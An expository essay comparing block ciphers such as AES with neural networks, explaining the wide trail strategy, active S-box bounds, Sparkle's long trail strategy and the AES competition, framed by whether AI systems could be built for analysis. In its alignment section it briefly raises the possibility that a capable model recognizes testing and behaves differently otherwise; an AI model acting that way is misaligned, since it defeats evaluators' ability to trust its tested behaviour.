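# Design for analysis in ciphers and in neural networks

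## What ciphers and neural networks are, and why they are compared

Design for analysis means choosing a system's parts so that people can derive claims about all of its behaviour from its structure, without trying every input, even if this makes the system slower or less powerful. Designers of ciphers, the algorithms that keep data secret, have worked this way for decades, but developers of neural networks, the technology behind current artificial intelligence (AI), mostly have not. A network gets its abilities from an automatic process called training, and the people who train it usually cannot explain in detail how the resulting network works. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system do what its developers and users intend, even when the system is very capable. Several writers have also compared ciphers and neural networks because the two are built in similar ways.

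### Block ciphers

A block cipher is a function that takes a fixed-length block of data (the plaintext) and a string of secret bits (the key) and produces an unreadable block of the same length (the ciphertext). Anyone with the key can run the function backwards to recover the plaintext. The most widely used block cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted in 2001. Its blocks are 128 bits long, and its keys are 128, 192 or 256 bits long.

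AES works by repeating a short sequence of steps, called a round. With a 128-bit key it runs ten rounds, the last slightly shorter than the rest. The block sits in a four-by-four grid of bytes, and each round changes the grid as follows:

1. Every byte passes through an S-box, a fixed table that swaps each of the 256 possible byte values for another one.
2. The rows of the grid shift sideways by different amounts, and then a fixed matrix multiplies each column, so that every byte of the new column depends on all four bytes of the old one. The shift and the multiplication together form the linear layer.
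3. The round mixes in 128 bits derived from the key, using XOR, which is addition of bits without carrying (1 + 1 = 0).

A change to one plaintext byte reaches four bytes after one round and all sixteen after two.

The cipher needs both the S-boxes and the linear layer. Without the linear layer, the cipher would encrypt each byte independently, and an attacker could tabulate the outputs for all 256 possible inputs at each of the sixteen positions. Without the S-boxes, every ciphertext bit would be an XOR of some plaintext bits and some key bits. One known plaintext and its ciphertext would give the attacker 128 linear equations in the 128 unknown key bits, which a laptop can solve immediately.

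### What counts as a break

An attacker can always try every key. For a 128-bit key, that means up to 2¹²⁸ trials, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. It could try every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard, AES's predecessor, in under a tenth of a second.

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken when someone finds a method faster than trying every key, even if the method is impractical. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2¹²⁶ steps. It is roughly four times faster than trying every key, so it counts as a break by this definition. The attack still takes too many steps to carry out, and AES remains widely used.

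Analysts usually also assume that the attacker has seen many plaintexts with their ciphertexts, and often that the attacker chose the plaintexts. They require that the attacker be unable to recover the key, or even to tell the cipher from a random shuffling of all possible blocks.

Cipher designers assume that the attacker knows the whole algorithm and lacks only the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set it out in 1883. Users can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing an algorithm may mean replacing every device that runs it. Secret algorithms also tend to become known. The maker of the Mifare Classic, a chip card common in public transport, kept the card's cipher secret, but researchers reconstructed it from the chip around 2008, and working attacks followed within months.

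Publication also lets other experts look for weaknesses that the designers missed. Schneier (2016), in *Teaching a Neural Network to Encrypt*, repeats the maxim known as Schneier's law: "Anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break." A designer's failure to break their own cipher is therefore weak evidence that it is secure, and years of failure by outsiders are much stronger evidence. Most new designs do not last that long. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that 99% of new ciphers are broken. His figure was a remark in conversation, not a count, but few cryptographers would dispute that the share is high.

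### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, and it too runs in steps, called layers. A simple layer takes the numbers *x* from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix *W*, adds a list of constants *b*, and applies a nonlinear function to each result separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The layer then computes

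*h* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*).

Each entry of *h* is the output of one neuron. The entries of *W* and *b* across all the layers are the weights, which determine what the network does. The nonlinear function serves the same purpose as an S-box. Without it, two layers would compute *W₂*(*W₁x*), which equals a single layer with the matrix *W₂W₁*, so adding layers would gain nothing.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The gradient of the loss shows, for every weight at once, how a small change in that weight would raise or lower the loss. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

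*θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for all the weights, *L* for the loss and *η* for a small step size. The process repeats over batch after batch until the loss stops falling or the budget runs out.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Further training on human judgements and on tasks turns it into something like an assistant. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. Attention brings information to each position in the text from other positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

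People choose a neural network's architecture, training data and loss function, and gradient descent then sets its parameters, a long list of numbers without documentation. The same neurons often represent many unrelated concepts (superposition).

### The resemblance

A round of AES and a layer of a transformer have a similar structure. Each applies a nonlinear operation to small pieces separately and mixes the pieces together, in either order, and each is repeated many times. *Why are neural networks and cryptographic ciphers so similar?* (Pope, 2025) develops this comparison. In a discussion of it, Pope and Patel attributed the similarity to a shared need for every part of the input to be able to affect every part of the output. Pope compared the process to stirring cake batter first one way and then the other. AES mixes its grid of bytes by rows and then by columns, while a transformer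 mixes across positions in attention and within each position in the MLP. The match is loose, since attention also contains nonlinear operations and the MLP also does some mixing.

The essay also covers how both kinds of system handle long inputs. A short digest of the essay quotes Pope calling one design "structurally identical" to the sponge construction, and pairs the sponge with recurrent networks. The sponge is the scheme inside SHA-3, a standard hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. The sponge keeps a fixed-size state, XORs in one chunk of the message, scrambles the state with a fixed function, and repeats until the message runs out. A recurrent network similarly reads a text one token at a time and updates a running state with the same layer at every step.

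A cipher's purpose is to turn structured data into something that looks random, while a neural network's is to extract structure from data that look disorderly, such as protein sequences. Pope says the technical difference lies in the derivative. Training works only if the gradient stays informative through many layers, so network designers add residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, and normalization steps, which keep the numbers in a steady range.

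Cryptanalysts, the people who attack ciphers, also differentiate. Bits allow no arbitrarily small step, so they use a difference in place of a derivative. They pick a change Δ and compare *E*(*x*) with *E*(*x* ⊕ Δ), where *E* is the cipher and ⊕ is XOR. If *E* were linear, the output difference would depend only on Δ, so the attacker could predict it with certainty. A differential attack looks for any such predictability that remains after many rounds. The cipher designer therefore has to ensure that no Δ leads to any particular output difference much more often than it would by chance. This is a stricter requirement than making the output difference large, which is how Pope describes the designer's aim. The designers of AES proved an upper limit on the probability of every trail, a specific path that a difference takes through the rounds.

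In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion of the essay, the commenter ajb argued that a cipher has to mix almost perfectly so that nobody can work back to the key or the plaintext, whereas a network can learn because it mixes imperfectly, and some trace of each weight's influence survives through the later layers to the output. A passage from Schneier's textbook, which appears in Gillogly (1995), *Re: coding and nnet's*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, makes a related point about using networks to attack ciphers. Networks suit problems where some solutions are better than others, because a learner can improve gradually, but key search doesn't allow gradual improvement. Against a sound cipher, a guess with 127 of the 128 key bits right decrypts to gibberish, just as a random guess does.

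In 1991 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest compared a cipher's secret key to the "target function" that a learning algorithm tries to find. *Researchers extend the use of deep learning for distinguishing encrypted text*, an article from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, quotes him and also compares keys to weights and attacks on ciphers to training. Both attacks and training try to infer hidden numbers from inputs and outputs, and a cipher is designed to make that inference fail. But keys and weights play very different roles. An AES key is 128 random bits inside a structure that people chose and published, and the analysis of the cipher relies on that structure. We can learn little about a language model's behaviour from its structure, and nearly all of what distinguishes it from an untrained network is in its weights.

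Several commenters thought the resemblance proved little. One, bux93, attributed it to hardware, because chips are good at multiplying many numbers in parallel and so both fields build on matrices. Another, dathinab, objected that almost any algorithm reads input into a state and produces output from it, and blamed observer bias. A third, tptacek, had already noticed the parallel between rounds and layers and felt "somewhat vindicated" by the essay, although the cryptographer Thomas Pornin had not found the observation especially profound when tptacek mentioned it to him a few months earlier. The objections still have merit. It is a mathematical fact that both systems need nonlinear steps, but many other algorithms need them too, and a similar outline does not mean that an analysis of one applies to the other.

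Ciphers and neural networks also use different number systems. Schneier (2025), in *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems*, reprints the abstract of a paper on running ciphers inside neural networks, which stresses that ciphers map bits to bits while networks map real numbers to real numbers. The researchers translated AES-128 into a network in the natural way, then easily recovered its secrets by feeding in numbers other than 0 and 1. Decades of analysis of AES had dealt with bits and did not cover such inputs.

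At least one cipher component keeps its guarantee when used in a neural network. Many ciphers use the Feistel construction, which builds a reversible step from any function *f*, even one that is not itself reversible. The step takes a pair (*x*, *y*) and outputs (*x*, *z*), where *z* = *y* + *f*(*x*). To undo it, one reads off *x*, computes *f*(*x*) again and subtracts it from *z*. RevNets, a network design from 2017, use a trained layer as *f*. The whole network can then run backwards, so the computer can recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them, which saves a great deal of memory. The proof of reversibility takes one line and holds for any weights training produces (up to rounding error), so nobody has to understand *f*. Reversibility is a small property, far from anything that alignment researchers worry about, but it follows from the structure alone.

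### The question for alignment

Schneier's 2016 post discusses a cipher that neural networks learned through training. Researchers at Google let the networks develop their own way of encrypting messages, without teaching them any known algorithm. The networks learned to communicate in a form that another network, trained to eavesdrop, could not read well. Schneier found the experiment interesting as AI research but judged the algorithm no good. Cryptographers want an argument that a cipher will resist attackers nobody has met yet, and resisting one weak attacker does not provide that.

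Alignment researchers face a version of the same problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Malicious users search for the inputs that testers missed. Pope noted that a tiny, well-chosen change to a picture can flip an image classifier's answer, a sensitivity that cipher designers work to achieve and network designers would like to remove. A very capable model might also recognize when it is being tested and behave differently at other times.

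Because ciphers face intelligent attackers, their designers choose parts that support claims about every input. Whether AI developers could do the same is an open question, and two differences make it hard. Cipher designers choose every entry of every S-box, while gradient descent sets a network's billions of weights. Cipher designers also have an exact target, which is a function that nobody without the key can tell from a random shuffling. For AI systems, no one has defined "does what its users intend" nearly as precisely.

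## What makes a cipher analyzable

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described cipher design as a game in which the designer chooses a cipher and then the analyst, who knows that choice, picks a method of attack. The designer tries to make even the best method take too much work. Shannon warned that resisting the standard attacks is not enough, because many ciphers built to resist every known method had later been broken by new ones.

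Shannon saw two ways to design a strong cipher. The designer can describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover anything the analyst might try, and then build the cipher to resist them. Or the designer can build the cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem known to be laborious, such as a large system of complicated equations. Shannon found these ideas hard to define precisely enough for theorems, so he offered them as principles.

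Public-key cryptography later relied on hard problems. The security of RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. McCurley (1998), in lecture notes, quoted Shannon's remark about laborious problems under the heading of complexity-theoretic security. Nobody has tied AES to a well-known hard problem. Its designers instead described two families of attack, differential and linear, in general terms. A linear attack looks for a group of plaintext bits and a group of later bits whose XORs agree slightly more or less often than half the time.

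Shannon also suggested building such ciphers by alternating substitutions with simple linear operations. AES has this form. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, call their method the wide trail strategy. It is a clear example of what makes a cipher analyzable, because a few facts about the cipher's parts are enough to prove a limit on every trail through it.

### Differences, trails and active S-boxes

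If two inputs to a round differ by Δ, XORing the round key into both leaves the difference unchanged, because (*x* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*x* ⊕ Δ ⊕ *k*) = Δ. The linear layer *L* always turns a difference Δ into *L*(Δ), so only the S-boxes add uncertainty about the difference.

For an S-box that works on bytes, one can calculate that uncertainty exactly by fixing a nonzero input difference and trying all 256 possible bytes. With the AES S-box, one output difference occurs for four of the bytes, 126 occur for two bytes each, and the other 129 never occur. A given output difference therefore has a probability of at most 4/256, or 2⁻⁶. A zero input difference always gives a zero output difference, and a nonzero input difference never does, because the S-box is reversible and so never sends two different bytes to the same value.

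A trail specifies the difference after every round. An S-box is active if the trail gives it a nonzero input difference. To get the trail's probability, analysts multiply the probabilities of its active S-boxes, which gives

P(trail) ≤ (2⁻⁶)ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of active S-boxes. The product is the trail's average probability over all keys, on the assumption that the keys of different rounds are independent.

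The designer can lower this limit by improving the S-boxes or by forcing more of them to be active. In *The Wide Trail Design Strategy*, Daemen and Rijmen explain why they chose the second. Better S-boxes have to be larger. By their figures, a 16-bit S-box could at best lower the limit per box from 2⁻⁶ to 2⁻¹⁴, and its table would take 128 kilobytes instead of 256 bytes. Spreading the difference across more S-boxes takes far fewer resources. If the linear layer did no spreading, a trail could get through four rounds with one active S-box per round and a probability of 2⁻²⁴.

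### The branch number

Daemen and Rijmen measure spreading by the branch number. Let *w*(*a*) be the number of nonzero bytes in a difference *a*. The branch number of a linear layer *L* is the smallest possible total of nonzero bytes before and after it:

*B*(*L*) = min over *a* ≠ 0 of [*w*(*a*) + *w*(*L*(*a*))].

The AES matrix acts on columns of four bytes. A difference in one input byte can reach at most four output bytes, so no such matrix can have a branch number above 1 + 4 = 5, and the AES matrix reaches 5. For example, the input difference (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the output difference (2, 1, 1, 3), with one active byte before and four after. An attacker can choose an input difference that makes some of the output cancel, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), which gives (1, 3, 0, 2). This has two active bytes before and three after, so the total is still five.

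The matrix comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where codes with this property are called maximum distance separable. A computer can also check the result, since a column has only about four billion possible differences.

Shifting the rows moves bytes without changing how many are active, so the branch number of the whole linear layer is also 5.

**Two-round theorem.** Any trail over two rounds has at least *B*(*L*) active S-boxes.

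The S-boxes of the first round change the values of the differences but not which bytes are active. The linear layer then turns some nonzero difference *a* into *L*(*a*). Adding the key does not change this difference, so *L*(*a*) enters the S-boxes of the second round. The first round has *w*(*a*) active S-boxes and the second has *w*(*L*(*a*)), and by definition their sum is at least *B*(*L*). For AES, *B*(*L*) is 5, so two rounds contain at least five active S-boxes.

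### Four rounds

Applying the theorem twice gives only ten active S-boxes in four rounds. One large matrix that mixes all sixteen bytes could have a branch number as high as 17, which would give 34. But each output byte would then depend on sixteen input bytes, which would take much more computation. AES reaches 25 active S-boxes with its small matrix and a well-chosen shift.

The shift moves the four bytes of each column into four different columns. Let *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *a*₄ be the differences entering the S-boxes of four successive rounds, and call a column active if it contains an active byte. The argument has three steps.

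1. Each active column of *a*₂ came out of a matrix multiplication in round one, which has at least five active bytes in its input and output together. The input bytes belong to *a*₁ and the output bytes to *a*₂. So *a*₁ and *a*₂ together have at least five active bytes for every active column of *a*₂.
2. By the same argument, *a*₃ and *a*₄ together have at least five active bytes for every active column of *a*₄.
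3. Now take any active multiplication in round two, with *p* active input bytes and *q* active output bytes, so that *p* + *q* ≥ 5. The shift collected the *p* input bytes from *p* different columns of *a*₂. In round three, the shift sends the *q* output bytes to *q* different columns, which stay active through that round's multiplication. So *a*₂ and *a*₄ together have at least five active columns.

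Five active columns with at least five active bytes each give a minimum of 25 active bytes. In general, the minimum is the square of the branch number. AES reaches this minimum with 1, 4, 16 and 4 active S-boxes in four successive rounds.

### The numbers for AES

With 25 active S-boxes, no four-round trail has an average probability above (2⁻⁶)²⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵⁰. AES has 2¹²⁸ possible plaintexts, which form 2¹²⁷ pairs with any given difference, so an attacker who uses every plaintext can expect one pair to follow a trail of probability 2⁻¹²⁷. Daemen and Rijmen therefore want every trail to have a probability below 2⁻¹²⁷ over all but two or three rounds of the cipher. Four rounds of AES are enough, because even at the maximum of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the average number of pairs that follow a trail is 2⁻²³, so for most keys no pair follows it.

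The linear case works almost the same way. An analyst XORs a selection of bits at one point in the cipher and another selection at a later point, and asks how often the two results agree. The correlation is

*C* = 2 × P(the results agree) − 1,

which is zero if they agree exactly half the time. A linear trail specifies a selection of bits after every round, and the correlations of its steps multiply. Mixing in the key can only change the sign of the product. The best correlation for the AES S-box is 2⁻³. The branch number for selections of bits is also 5, so the same theorems give 25 active S-boxes and a correlation of at most 2⁻⁷⁵.

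An attacker needs roughly 1/*C*² known plaintexts to detect a correlation of *C*, so detecting a correlation of 2⁻⁶⁴ would take all 2¹²⁸ possible plaintexts. Daemen and Rijmen add a factor of 128, the number of key bits, which lowers the threshold for a single trail to 2⁻⁷¹. If every trail is below 2⁻⁷¹, a total above 2⁻⁶⁴ needs more than 128 trails whose correlations have the same sign. Each trail's sign sets a condition on the key bits, and a key is very unlikely to meet all the conditions.

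| | Differential trails | Linear trails |
|---|---|---|
| Best value for one S-box | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻³ |
| Fewest active S-boxes in four rounds | 25 | 25 |
| Limit for any four-round trail | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁵ |
| Threshold | 2⁻¹²⁷ | 2⁻⁷¹ |

AES-128 has ten rounds, and any eight consecutive rounds contain at least 50 active S-boxes, so no differential trail across them has a probability above 2⁻³⁰⁰. The designers added the extra rounds partly because other kinds of attack, which trail bounds don't cover, already worked against versions with six or seven rounds.

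### The choices behind the proof

AES mixes the key in only by XOR. This leaves differences unchanged, so the minimum of 25 active S-boxes over four rounds holds for every key. Daemen and Rijmen call ciphers of this type key-alternating, and recommend them because they are easy to analyze. If AES used key bits to choose between matrices, its designers would have had to establish the branch number of every matrix a key could select.

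The same round repeats, so the four-round theorem applies to any four consecutive rounds. Daemen and Rijmen first prove the theorem for a cipher that alternates two kinds of round, one that mixes within columns and one that mixes across them. They then extend it to a cipher that repeats a single round. AES applies the same S-box to each byte separately, so moving the bytes before or after the S-boxes gives the same result. Daemen and Rijmen can therefore rearrange four identical rounds into two of each kind. They say they wanted a single round to make programs and chips smaller, so the same choice served both efficiency and analysis.

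Counting active S-boxes requires knowing only that the S-box is reversible, and its highest differential probability is used only in the last step. In *The Rijndael Block Cipher*, the proposal for the cipher that became AES, Daemen and Rijmen (1999) note that users who suspect a hidden weakness in the S-box could replace it. They expect that even a table with average properties would resist differential and linear attacks. Rough arithmetic supports this. A randomly chosen 8-bit table might have a highest differential probability of 12/256, or about 2⁻⁴·⁴. That would give a limit of only 2⁻¹¹⁰ over four rounds, but 2⁻²²¹ over eight.

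Because of these choices, the analysis needs only two small calculations: filling in a 256 × 256 table for the S-box and finding the branch number of a four-by-four matrix. The rest is a proof that fits on a page and covers every trail. Testing could not cover them all, since there are 2¹²⁸ − 1 nonzero starting differences, and each can lead to an enormous number of trails.

### Why the bound is not a proof of security

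Daemen and Rijmen call the restriction of trail probabilities "a sound design strategy" and add that it "doesn't result in a proof of security". The main difficulty is that an attacker doesn't care which trail a pair follows. The attacker chooses the input difference *a*, looks for an output difference *b*, and benefits from every trail that connects them. Cryptographers call the pair (*a*, *b*) a differential. Its probability is a sum over trails:

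P(*a*, *b*) = Σ P(*Q*), over all trails *Q* from *a* to *b*.

Many small terms can add up to a large sum. No design can rule this out entirely, because for any fixed key the 2¹²⁷ pairs must produce some output differences, each with a probability of at least 2⁻¹²⁷.

The designers argue that an attacker can't predict which differentials will be large. If only 2⁻²³ pairs follow a trail on average, then the pairs behind a large differential nearly all follow different trails. With another key, pairs would follow other trails, and the large differential would probably disappear. This argument assumes that pairs are distributed over the trails like independent random events, which is not true of some ciphers. Trails can cluster, meaning that many of them share the same start and end, and their combined probability is then much higher than that of any single trail. In 2001 Daemen and Rijmen listed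 as an open problem whether trails cluster in ciphers with the structure of AES.

Later work partly answered the question by bounding the whole sum. Keliher and Sui (2005), in *Exact Maximum Expected Differential and Linear Probability for 2-Round Advanced Encryption Standard*, found that the most likely differential over two rounds of AES has an average probability of 53/2³⁴, about 1.66 × 2⁻²⁹. The best single trail has five active S-boxes and a probability of 2⁻³⁰. Adding up all the trails therefore has a modest effect over two rounds. It raises the maximum differential probability by a factor of 3.3 and the corresponding quantity for linear attacks, the squared correlation, by a factor of about 6.6.

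The fourth power of the two-round value is an upper bound for four or more rounds. Four rounds of AES amount to two layers of larger S-boxes, separated by a linear layer of branch number 5. Each larger S-box covers four bytes and two rounds. A general theorem about such layers gives the bound, which is about 1.88 × 2⁻¹¹⁴ for differentials, roughly five times tighter than the best earlier bound, and about 1.80 × 2⁻¹¹⁰ for linear attacks.

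These bounds are much weaker than the ones for single trails, and they do not meet the thresholds. The differential bound is about 15,000 times higher than 2⁻¹²⁷. An attacker who could reach it would still need around 10³⁴ pairs of chosen plaintexts, so it is reassuring in practice. But it stays the same however many rounds the cipher has, which suggests that it reflects the limits of the proof more than the strength of AES. It also depends on details of the S-box that don't affect the count of active S-boxes. The AES S-box combines the multiplicative inverse in a field of 256 elements with a linear scrambling. Removing the scrambling leaves the best probability for one S-box at 2⁻⁶ and the count at 25, but changes the exact maximum differential probability over two rounds.

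The second difficulty is that all these figures are averages over keys, whereas an attacker faces one key. For a single key, the number of pairs that follow a trail is a whole number, so the trail's probability is either zero or at least 2⁻¹²⁷. A value of 2⁻¹⁵⁰ can only be an average. Daemen and Rijmen stated in *AES and the Wide Trail Design Strategy* (2002) that the probability of a trail in ciphers like AES does not depend on the key. But their *Plateau Characteristics* (2007) proved that every two-round AES trail either has the same probability for all keys, or has probability zero for some keys and one fixed positive value for the others. Nearly all trails over four or more rounds follow the same pattern.

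For almost every key, some two-round trail has a probability of 32/2³², eight times the highest average for any such trail. *Two-Round AES Differentials* (Daemen and Rijmen, 2006) had reported much larger gaps, with fixed-key probabilities up to 2¹⁰⁰ times the average. Most of that factor follows from counting pairs. If all 32 S-boxes in two rounds are active and each contributes 2⁻⁷, the average is 2⁻²²⁴, and for any key that lets even one pair follow the trail, the probability is at least 2⁹⁷ times that. Such a trail is still useless to an attacker, because hardly any key allows it.

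The 2007 paper also contains an artificial example of how badly an average can mislead. Take any strong reversible function *ρ* and define a cipher by

*E*(*x*) = *ρ*⁻¹(*k* ⊕ *ρ*(*x*)).

Averaged over all keys, the probability of every differential is no higher than it is for *ρ*, which can be very low. But with the all-zero key, the cipher returns its input unchanged, so every difference passes through with certainty. Daemen and Rijmen do not expect AES to stray this far from its averages, but they conclude that the common practice of treating a trail's average probability as its probability for a particular key isn't justified.

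Baignères and Vaudenay (2005) proved a stronger theorem for a version of AES that replaces the fixed S-boxes with random, independent ones and is otherwise unchanged. This version resists differential and linear attacks after four inner rounds, with all clustering taken into account. As the rounds increase, its differential and linear probabilities quickly approach the ideal value, 1/(2¹²⁸ − 1). This is good evidence that the linear layer of AES works as intended, but the theorem does not apply directly to AES, which uses the same fixed S-box throughout.

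### What analyzability is not

A cipher is analyzable with respect to particular claims. For AES, people can derive a strong limit on single trails and a weaker one on whole differentials, but they have no general limit on attacks that use neither differences nor linear correlations. A proof of security would have to cover every attack. Such a proof exists for the one-time pad, which XORs the message with a random, single-use key of the same length, but not for AES or any other practical block cipher.

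Publication is also separate from analyzability, because how much outsiders can derive from a published design depends on the design. Several companies publish the complete weights of large language models, but reading the weights does not give anyone a claim about all inputs comparable to the theorem that every nonzero four-round trail in AES has at least 25 active S-boxes. A company that kept a cipher like AES secret could still prove that theorem for itself.

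A cipher can have a short description and still be hard to analyze. Speck, a family of ciphers that the US National Security Agency published in 2013, has a round made of two rotations, an addition and two XORs, and a programmer can write the whole cipher in a few lines. Designs like this are called ARX, for addition, rotation and XOR. Their only nonlinear step is ordinary addition, in which a carry can run from one end of a 32-bit word to the other. They have no small table to examine and no natural division into bytes on which to count active S-boxes. For years, the only formal bounds on such ciphers came from computer searches through the possible trails, which became too slow for blocks of more than about 64 bits. The 64-bit version of Speck has 26 or 27 rounds, and the paper on Sparkle lists search results for its differential trails up to nine rounds.

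### The long trail strategy

Sparkle is a family of fixed, keyless scrambling functions on 256, 384 or 512 bits, intended for small devices such as sensors. Its designers, Beierle, Biryukov and colleagues, wanted the speed of ARX together with bounds like those of AES. *Lightweight AEAD and Hashing using the Sparkle Permutation Family* describes how they combined the two through the long trail strategy, which some of them had introduced for an earlier cipher, Sparx.

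Alzette is a small ARX function that serves as the S-box in designs that divide the state into 64-bit branches. It is much too large to tabulate but small enough for a computer search, which finds that the best trail through one application, or four rounds, has probability 2⁻⁶. No trail has a probability above 2⁻³² over two consecutive applications, or above 2⁻⁵² over three.

Multiplying the value for one application would give only 2⁻¹² for two and 2⁻¹⁸ for three. Most of the strength therefore comes from letting a difference run through several applications of Alzette without interference from other branches. A linear layer that mixed all the branches in every step would break up these runs, and the designers could not use the better bounds. Sparkle's linear layer changes only half the branches and copies the other half, as in a Feistel construction. This guarantees long runs and still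 spreads differences between the branches.

To bound a whole trail, the designers first consider only which branches are active in each step. With at most eight branches there are at most 255 such patterns per step, so a program can go through the possible sequences. It splits each sequence into runs of active boxes and multiplies the bounds for those runs. In one of the paper's examples, a cipher with two branches has six active boxes over four steps, in runs of one, two and three. With Alzette's bounds, this would give a bound of 2⁻⁶ × 2⁻³² × 2⁻⁵² = 2⁻⁹⁰. Counting the six boxes separately would give 2⁻³⁶.

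The two strategies therefore require different behavior from the linear layer. In AES, it should always spread a difference to as many S-boxes as possible, while in Sparkle, a difference that stays where it is can lower the trail's probability. People analyze both in the same way, first studying a small nonlinear part exhaustively and then using the structure of the linear layer to extend the result to the whole state. Beierle and colleagues argue that ciphers of either type are easier to study than traditional ARX designs.

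Being able to calculate the bounds also made Sparkle faster, because its designers could work out how many steps each use of the function needs instead of adding a large margin everywhere. Their hash function Esch256, which uses the 384-bit version, applies seven steps after most message blocks and eleven after the last.

Their bounds have the same weak points as those for AES. The calculation assumes that independent keys separate the rounds, but Sparkle has no round keys. The designers tested this assumption experimentally and found it a good approximation. They also checked Alzette for clustering, which was negligible for differences and slight for linear trails. Over eight rounds, the best single linear trail has a correlation of 2⁻¹⁷, while the measured correlation from the combined effect was about 2⁻¹⁵·⁸.

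## Why cipher designers prefer simple, explained parts

Designers who keep a cipher simple usually give three reasons: outsiders can analyze it faster, it has less room for a hidden weakness (accidental or deliberate), and with few parts, the designer can explain why each one is there. Simple ciphers don't always come with an explanation, though. Speck fits into a few lines of code, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) first published it without saying why it had chosen that design.

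### The AES competition

Much of the evidence that simplicity speeds up analysis comes from the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for designs to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It received fifteen, narrowed them to five in August 1999 and chose Rijndael a year later. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain the choice in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*. Security was the main criterion, and simplicity was one of the secondary ones.

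The AES finalists differed widely in structure. IBM's MARS has sixteen keyed rounds, with eight unkeyed rounds before them and eight after, and it combines S-boxes, multiplication, addition and rotations whose distance depends on the data. RC6, from RSA Laboratories, repeats one short round twenty times and has no S-boxes. Serpent, by Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen, has 32 rounds of small S-boxes and a linear layer. Twofish, from a team around Bruce Schneier, is a sixteen-round Feistel cipher whose S-boxes depend on the key.

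By May 2000, when public comments closed, analysts had attacked only shortened or simplified versions of the five AES finalists. Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues (2000), in *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection*, summarized those attacks with a "safety factor", a cipher's full number of rounds divided by the largest number attacked, so a broken cipher has a safety factor of 1.

| Finalist | Full rounds | Most rounds attacked | Safety factor | NIST on its structure |
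|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 16 keyed, 16 unkeyed | 11 keyed, without the unkeyed rounds | 1.90 | Complexity may have hindered analysis |
| RC6 | 20 | 15, or 17 for a few weak keys | 1.18 | Simplicity may have helped analysis |
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14 | 7, 7 or 9 | 1.11, 1.33 or 1.56 | Fairly simple, which may have helped |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 3.56 | Simple, which may have helped |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 2.67 | Critics said complexity made analysis difficult |

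NIST was cautious in these remarks and admitted that experts disagreed about what simplicity was. Several public comments called MARS complicated, but its designers replied that MARS took fewer lines than Rijndael, Serpent or Twofish in one set of C programs. Most people considered RC6 the simplest finalist, although it uses multiplication, which is arguably more complicated than the operations ciphers normally use. The MARS team also pointed out that the published linear analysis of RC5, the even simpler predecessor of RC6, contained an error that went unnoticed for three years.

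Nechvatal and colleagues were more definite about two structural properties. Serpent and Rijndael mix in the key only by XOR, which gives analysts one natural notion of difference and makes the analysis "relatively clean". The other three finalists mix in the key with more than one operation, so analyzing them requires more estimates. Some ciphers also come in small versions, with a 16-bit block for example, on which analysts can run complete experiments and learn something about the full cipher. RC6 and Rijndael scale down by design, and Serpent's designers plausibly said that theirs would too, but other researchers complained that MARS had no smaller version and that a realistic small Twofish was hard to build.

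### Why counting broken rounds can mislead

NIST warned against relying heavily on counts of broken rounds like those in the table, which favour Serpent and Twofish over Rijndael. The number of rounds broken depends on the cipher's strength and also on how much work analysts have put in. In a fixed period, analysts will get further with a cipher that is easier to understand, or that descends from one people have already attacked, so it will look weaker than an equally strong rival that nobody has had time to understand. The count also favours novel techniques, which in NIST's words "have not yet stood the test of time", and it gives little information about attacks that nobody has invented yet.

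The rounds are not comparable, because a Feistel cipher such as Twofish needs two rounds to change the whole block, while Rijndael changes all of it in one. The attacks differ too. The nine-round attack on Rijndael works only with 256-bit keys and requires encryptions under 255 other keys related to the secret one. The Twofish team still used the nine-round figure for all three key lengths, because there were too few results to treat each length separately.

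Schneier and colleagues admitted that their measure favours ciphers that have received little cryptanalysis, but called this unavoidable in an objective comparison. They also argued that "the simplest algorithms are often the easiest to break", citing RC6 and Rijndael, the two simplest finalists, where attacks had reached the most rounds, 17 and 9. Their figures only partly support this, because attacks had also reached nine rounds of Serpent and eleven keyed rounds of MARS. RC6 and Rijndael stand out because they have few rounds beyond those attacked, which their designers accepted for the sake of speed.

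The Twofish team based its argument for some complexity on how the attacks on Rijndael worked. Every step of Rijndael acts on whole bytes, which is why its designers could count active bytes and prove a bound on every trail. The best attacks on shortened Rijndael exploit the same regularity. The Twofish team therefore recommended "both some math and some muddle". They built the core of Twofish from S-boxes and a matrix of the same type as the one in AES, so people can prove things about it. They then added rotations by a single bit, so that a pattern lined up with the bytes in one round no longer lines up in the next. They explained each of these complications in their submission.

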